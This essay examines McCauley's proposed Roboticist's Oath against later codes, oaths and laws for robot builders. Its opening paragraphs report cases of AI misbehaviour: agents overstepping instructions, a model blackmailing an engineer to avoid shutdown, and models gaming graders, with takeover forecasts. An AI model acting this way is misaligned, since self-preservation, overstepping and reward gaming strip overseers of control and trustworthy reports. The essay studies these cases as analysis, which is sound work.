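When McCauley wrote, anyone arguing about a robot rebellion had to rely on stories and thought experiments. There are now real cases of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

These cases matter because they happened outside fiction, and to a company that was trying to prevent them. Without knowing how often the agents behaved well, we can't tell from a count of 19 how common such behaviour is. Overstepping instructions during one task is also very different from seeking lasting power over people. The cases are much stronger evidence that machines can do things their makers don't intend than that a takeover is coming.

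The blackmail tests by Kutasov and colleagues are closer to what Omohundro described, since a model that blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down is doing roughly what he predicted. But better training greatly reduced the blackmail, as we would expect if the behaviour depends on how people build the system.

If the researchers are right that science fiction was partly to blame, the stories that McCauley thought had misled the public may also have set a bad example for machines. A model that imitates a rebellious robot can do the same damage as one that has calculated the advantages of rebelling. The cause matters mainly to the people trying to correct the model, who might have to change either the stories it learns from or the goals it pursues.

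Some leading researchers now fear much worse. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *Forbes Australia* in November 2026. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. There is no record of past takeovers against which to check this forecast. But Christiano helped develop the training methods in question, so McCauley's explanation of the fear as a misconception of technology doesn't fit his case well.

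Some experts still think the danger is overstated. One current dispute is about whether artificial selection could give machines motives of their own, a question Holland's book also raises. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, they pass on their traits, and some versions survive and spread more than others. He expects natural selection to make them selfish. *The selfish machine*, published in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, critiques his argument.

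Selection may not always lead to selfishness. Wolves compete for their own survival, but dog breeders choose which animals to keep, and they have often chosen tame ones. AI developers can likewise discard a disobedient model and build on an obedient one. If they choose well, competition between companies could even favour obedient machines.

Christiano worries about how well developers can choose among models. A dog breeder can live with an animal for years before deciding whether to breed from it, but developers have to judge a model largely by its performance in training and tests. A model that has learned to please the graders may score as well as one that is trying to help.

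## What did McCauley ask of robot builders, and who took it up?

McCauley asked robot builders to take a Roboticist's Oath, modelled on the oath that doctors take. He no longer expected robots to follow the Three Laws themselves. Even if nobody can build the laws into a machine, the people who make it can still promise to honour the spirit of the laws.

The promise was partly for the public's benefit. Robohub points out that characters in Asimov's stories say the Laws gave people enough confidence in robots to overcome the Frankenstein complex. A friendlier design wouldn't give people that confidence, because those with this fear distrust intelligent robots whatever they look like. Once McCauley had given up on the Laws, he needed another source of confidence, so he turned to the builders.

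Some builders may have felt they were already doing what he asked, though an oath would make it a public commitment. Maja Matarić ended her reply to his survey, posted on the University of Memphis page, by saying that the goals behind Asimov's rules were a priority for any robot system that interacts with people, "so the spirit is very much alive and well".

An oath would also be a weaker safeguard than the Laws it replaced, because people often break promises, while Asimov's robots could not break the Laws. An oath is a spoken rule for humans, and Doug Blank had warned McCauley that a clever robot would follow spoken rules about as well as humans do.

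### What a roboticist would swear

New physicians in ancient Greece swore the original Hippocratic Oath to several healing gods, according to *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a 2020 Mondaq article by the lawyer John Weaver. Most medical schools don't require the oath today, but many still do, using a version that Louis Lasagna, an academic dean of medicine, wrote in 1964. McCauley cites Lasagna's version in the journal article.

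Brown University's *Who Will Drive the Revolution?* opens with the clause of McCauley's oath in which roboticists promise to remember that "artificially intelligent machines are for the benefit of humanity" and to "strive to contribute to the human race" through what they create. The wording echoes Lasagna's oath, in which doctors promise to remember several things about their calling and to act "for the benefit of the sick".

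McCauley's clause refers to humanity where Lasagna's refers to the sick. This is a bigger change than it looks, because a doctor usually knows who the patient is and can ask what the patient wants, while a roboticist can't consult humanity. D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, raises the same difficulty about proposals for AI developers to talk to everyone their work affects, and asks who should represent humanity if that means all of it. In this respect the clause is closer to Asimov's Zeroth Law, which protects humanity as a whole, than to the First Law, which protects each person.

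Doctors who take Lasagna's oath also promise not to "play at God". McCauley thought the public feared roboticists for doing that. Medicine was therefore a natural model for him, since most people let doctors use their power over life and death.

### A robot with a known fault

Suppose a company has built a robot that lifts frail people out of bed, and an engineer discovers that its grip fails about once in a million lifts. The company plans to put 1,000 of these robots into homes, where each will make 20 lifts a day. At 20,000 lifts a day, the robots will drop somebody every 50 days on average. A fix will take six months to develop, and the managers want to ship now and repair the robots later.

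An engineer who had sworn to benefit humanity could argue for either course. If the company ships, its robots will probably drop three or four people before the repair is ready. They will also make about 3.6 million lifts in that time, some for people who would otherwise have fallen trying to get up alone. The spirit of the First Law doesn't settle the matter, because the law also forbids allowing harm through inaction, and keeping the robots in a warehouse is a kind of inaction. After the clause, Brown University observes that robot ethics often focuses on the problems with creating robots, although some populations are in need. On that reading, McCauley's oath could be a reason to build more robots.

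The Three Laws could not resolve this conflict between harms, and now a person has to. That is some improvement, because the engineer can compare the injuries, find out how often human carers drop people, and ask the families what risk they would accept. But the clause gives little help with the decision, and two engineers could keep the same promise in good faith and act in opposite ways.

Later codes offer more definite help. *A Hippocratic Oath for Technologists* (Abbas, Senges and Howard, 2018) makes telling the truth about a technology's disadvantages one of the three pillars of its creed. An engineer who followed it would at least have to make sure buyers knew about the grip.

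McCauley called for personal responsibility and also suggested safety constraints. In *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014), Riek and Howard show how a professional code can include such constraints. They require an obvious way to switch the robot off and a way for investigators to reconstruct its decisions for a court. They also want the robot's status displayed to users in real time as far as is reasonable. A builder who followed this code might still ship the lifting robot, but a carer could stop it, and after an accident the company would find it harder to blame the person in the bed.

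The roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods gave the strictest answer in "Beyond Asimov" (2009), which replaced the Three Laws with three of their own. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. If the standard for lifting machines allowed one failure in ten million lifts, the robot with the bad grip could not be deployed, whatever good it might do.

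Murphy and Woods's second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so a child and a nurse wouldn't have the same authority over it. This addresses whether a robot must obey anyone who gives it an order, which Asimov's Second Law left open. Murphy and Woods's third law gives the robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can hand control smoothly to someone else. Both laws describe the robot's behaviour, but engineers would have to design and test that behaviour before they could deploy the robot under the first law.

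Murphy and Woods can be stricter than McCauley because they rely on standards that other people have written, so the engineer doesn't have to work out what benefits humanity. But many new kinds of robot have no good standard, and Murphy and Woods's first law is nearly as vague as McCauley's oath for those robots.

### Who would enforce it?

*Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), by Siafakas, a professor of thoracic medicine at the University of Crete, has the most detailed plan for enforcing an oath. Siafakas wants AI scientists to swear it early in their careers, preferably at graduation or when they earn a licence to practise. Those who broke it could lose the right to work in AI.

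But AI researchers don't need a licence, as Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist at Boston University and a visiting researcher at Google, told D'Agostino. Nobody can therefore bar them from the field by revoking one.

This matters most when an employer asks for something dangerous. A doctor can refuse by saying that they would lose their licence, and any replacement the hospital hired would run the same risk. The engineer who found the faulty grip can refuse too, but the company can give the job to a colleague. Siafakas hopes an oath would protect scientists from malicious employers, but it could do so only if nearly everyone who might replace them faced the same penalty.

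Getting everyone to swear an oath would be hard. D'Agostino notes that people come to AI research from agriculture, finance, the military and many other fields, and so have less in common than doctors do. Siafakas would also have programmers and even logic theorists take it. McCauley's roboticist makes a promise about "my creations", but a modern robot rarely has one creator. One team may write the software that controls an arm, another may build the arm, and a third company may sell the result.

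Critics also suspect that oaths improve appearances more than conduct. John Nosta, a member of Google's Health Advisory Board, told D'Agostino that an oath felt more like "a 'feel good' tactic than a practical solution". He compared AI to fire, which people manage with legislation and insurance. The record of corporate ethics gives his suspicion some support. In 2019, Google dissolved a new AI ethics board in less than two weeks, after employees objected to a member who ran a drone company that used AI for military purposes.

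Medicine's record with oaths is mixed. Siafakas and D'Agostino both acknowledge that the Hippocratic Oath didn't prevent the Nazi doctors' experiments or the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated and never obtained their informed consent. Siafakas nevertheless counts the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report, two foundations of modern research ethics, among the documents that grew out of the oath. Both made participants' consent central. But because the code followed the Nazi experiments and the report followed Tuskegee, each after it had become clear that a doctor's conscience was not enough, they are better evidence for written rules than for oaths.

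An oath with real penalties would also let whoever decided what "benefits humanity" end a researcher's career, and they might use that power against work that was merely unpopular. For example, a university under political pressure could accuse a scientist of breaking the oath by studying how AI systems deceive people, even if the research was meant to prevent that deception. An oath without penalties would largely avoid this risk but would lose most of its force.

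Advocates reply that nobody expects an oath to work alone. In medicine it works alongside licensing, malpractice law and ethics committees. Siafakas agrees that personal responsibility is insufficient and wants institutions that distinguish crimes and malpractice from accidents, regulators with influence over research funding, and perhaps an international treaty enforced by a world court. With all of that in place, though, most of the effect would come from the regulators. The oath would remind people of their duties and give a worried engineer something to cite in a meeting.

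Even that could be useful where there are no other checks. Riek and Howard observed in 2014 that university researchers often had to answer to a review board, while companies in the United States could sell most consumer robots with little or no ethical oversight. The law has since become stricter in some places. When D'Agostino wrote about the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, it was still a bill. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. McCauley wanted individual builders to feel responsible, and penalties on companies may or may not have that effect.

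Aaron Sloman compared robot designers with the designers of nuclear power plants. His comparison also suggests that an oath would not be enough, because governments require more than a promise before they let anyone open a nuclear plant.

### Who took up the idea?

The clearest sign that anyone took up McCauley's oath is a Brown University page that credits him by name. The page uses the oath to introduce a point about robot ethics, not as a pledge for roboticists to sign. Other people went on proposing oaths and codes for builders of robots and AI, but several of the best-documented ones have different origins.

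Siafakas doesn't cite McCauley, though he does cite a 2011 paper on artificial conscious moral agents by Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and McCauley's old collaborator at Memphis, Stan Franklin. He traces the idea of a scientists' oath to the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist and peace campaigner Joseph Rotblat, among others, and says that their proposals never became universal. He suspects that they came too late, after scientists had built nuclear weapons. The idea was also in the news when McCauley was writing. Siafakas cites a 2007 BBC report that Britain's "science head" was backing an ethics code.

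Riek and Howard don't cite McCauley either. They credit the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, who had called for a code, and Brandon Ingram and colleagues, who had written one for robotics engineers in 2010. D'Agostino's survey of the debate doesn't mention McCauley. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) is even closer to his work in subject, and refers to *R.U.R.* and to research on why humanlike robots disturb people, but its bibliography doesn't include him.

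In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, on the website of the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, Murphy explains how "Beyond Asimov" came about. She had been reading *Living Safely with Robots* and *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen's book on teaching robots right from wrong. She was exasperated that people still treated Asimov's Laws as a gold standard for robot ethics when they were "a literary device". She thought *Moral Machines* made a strong, though unintentional, case that Asimov would be sued if he manufactured robots. She drafted her alternative laws one Saturday morning, and Woods improved them with examples of how automation fails. Murphy insisted on three laws, to match Asimov's.

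Murphy and McCauley therefore reached a similar conclusion by similar reasoning, but that isn't evidence that one influenced the other. Anyone who gives up on making the robot responsible is likely to turn to its makers, and doctors are an obvious model for them because the medical profession has a famous promise about harm.

Several later advocates also want an oath, but they take seriously the danger of a robot rebellion, which McCauley dismissed. He wanted builders to help calm the fear of one. The RSA, a British charity, recommended a pledge partly because it might help prevent the rise of hostile machine intelligence, according to Computing's *Make AI developers sign Hippocratic Oath, urges ethics report*. Siafakas hopes an oath will help stop superintelligent AI from becoming humanity's last invention.

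The University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, a public draft, by contrast opens with a verse from the Letter of James about humility and commits its signatories to the dignity and worth of "every natural human person". Sloman would probably have objected to "natural", since he had told McCauley that it could be wrong to hold an equally intelligent robot to different ethical laws.

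Riek and Howard set aside both robot rebellions and robot rights. They argue that films like *The Terminator* distract people from more ordinary problems, such as what happens when a research project ends and a child with autism loses a therapy robot they have become attached to. They also think Asimov's Laws have dominated the discussion so much that such problems get overlooked. The Laws still have appeal. The only reader comment under D'Agostino's article recites all three and says they address the issue.
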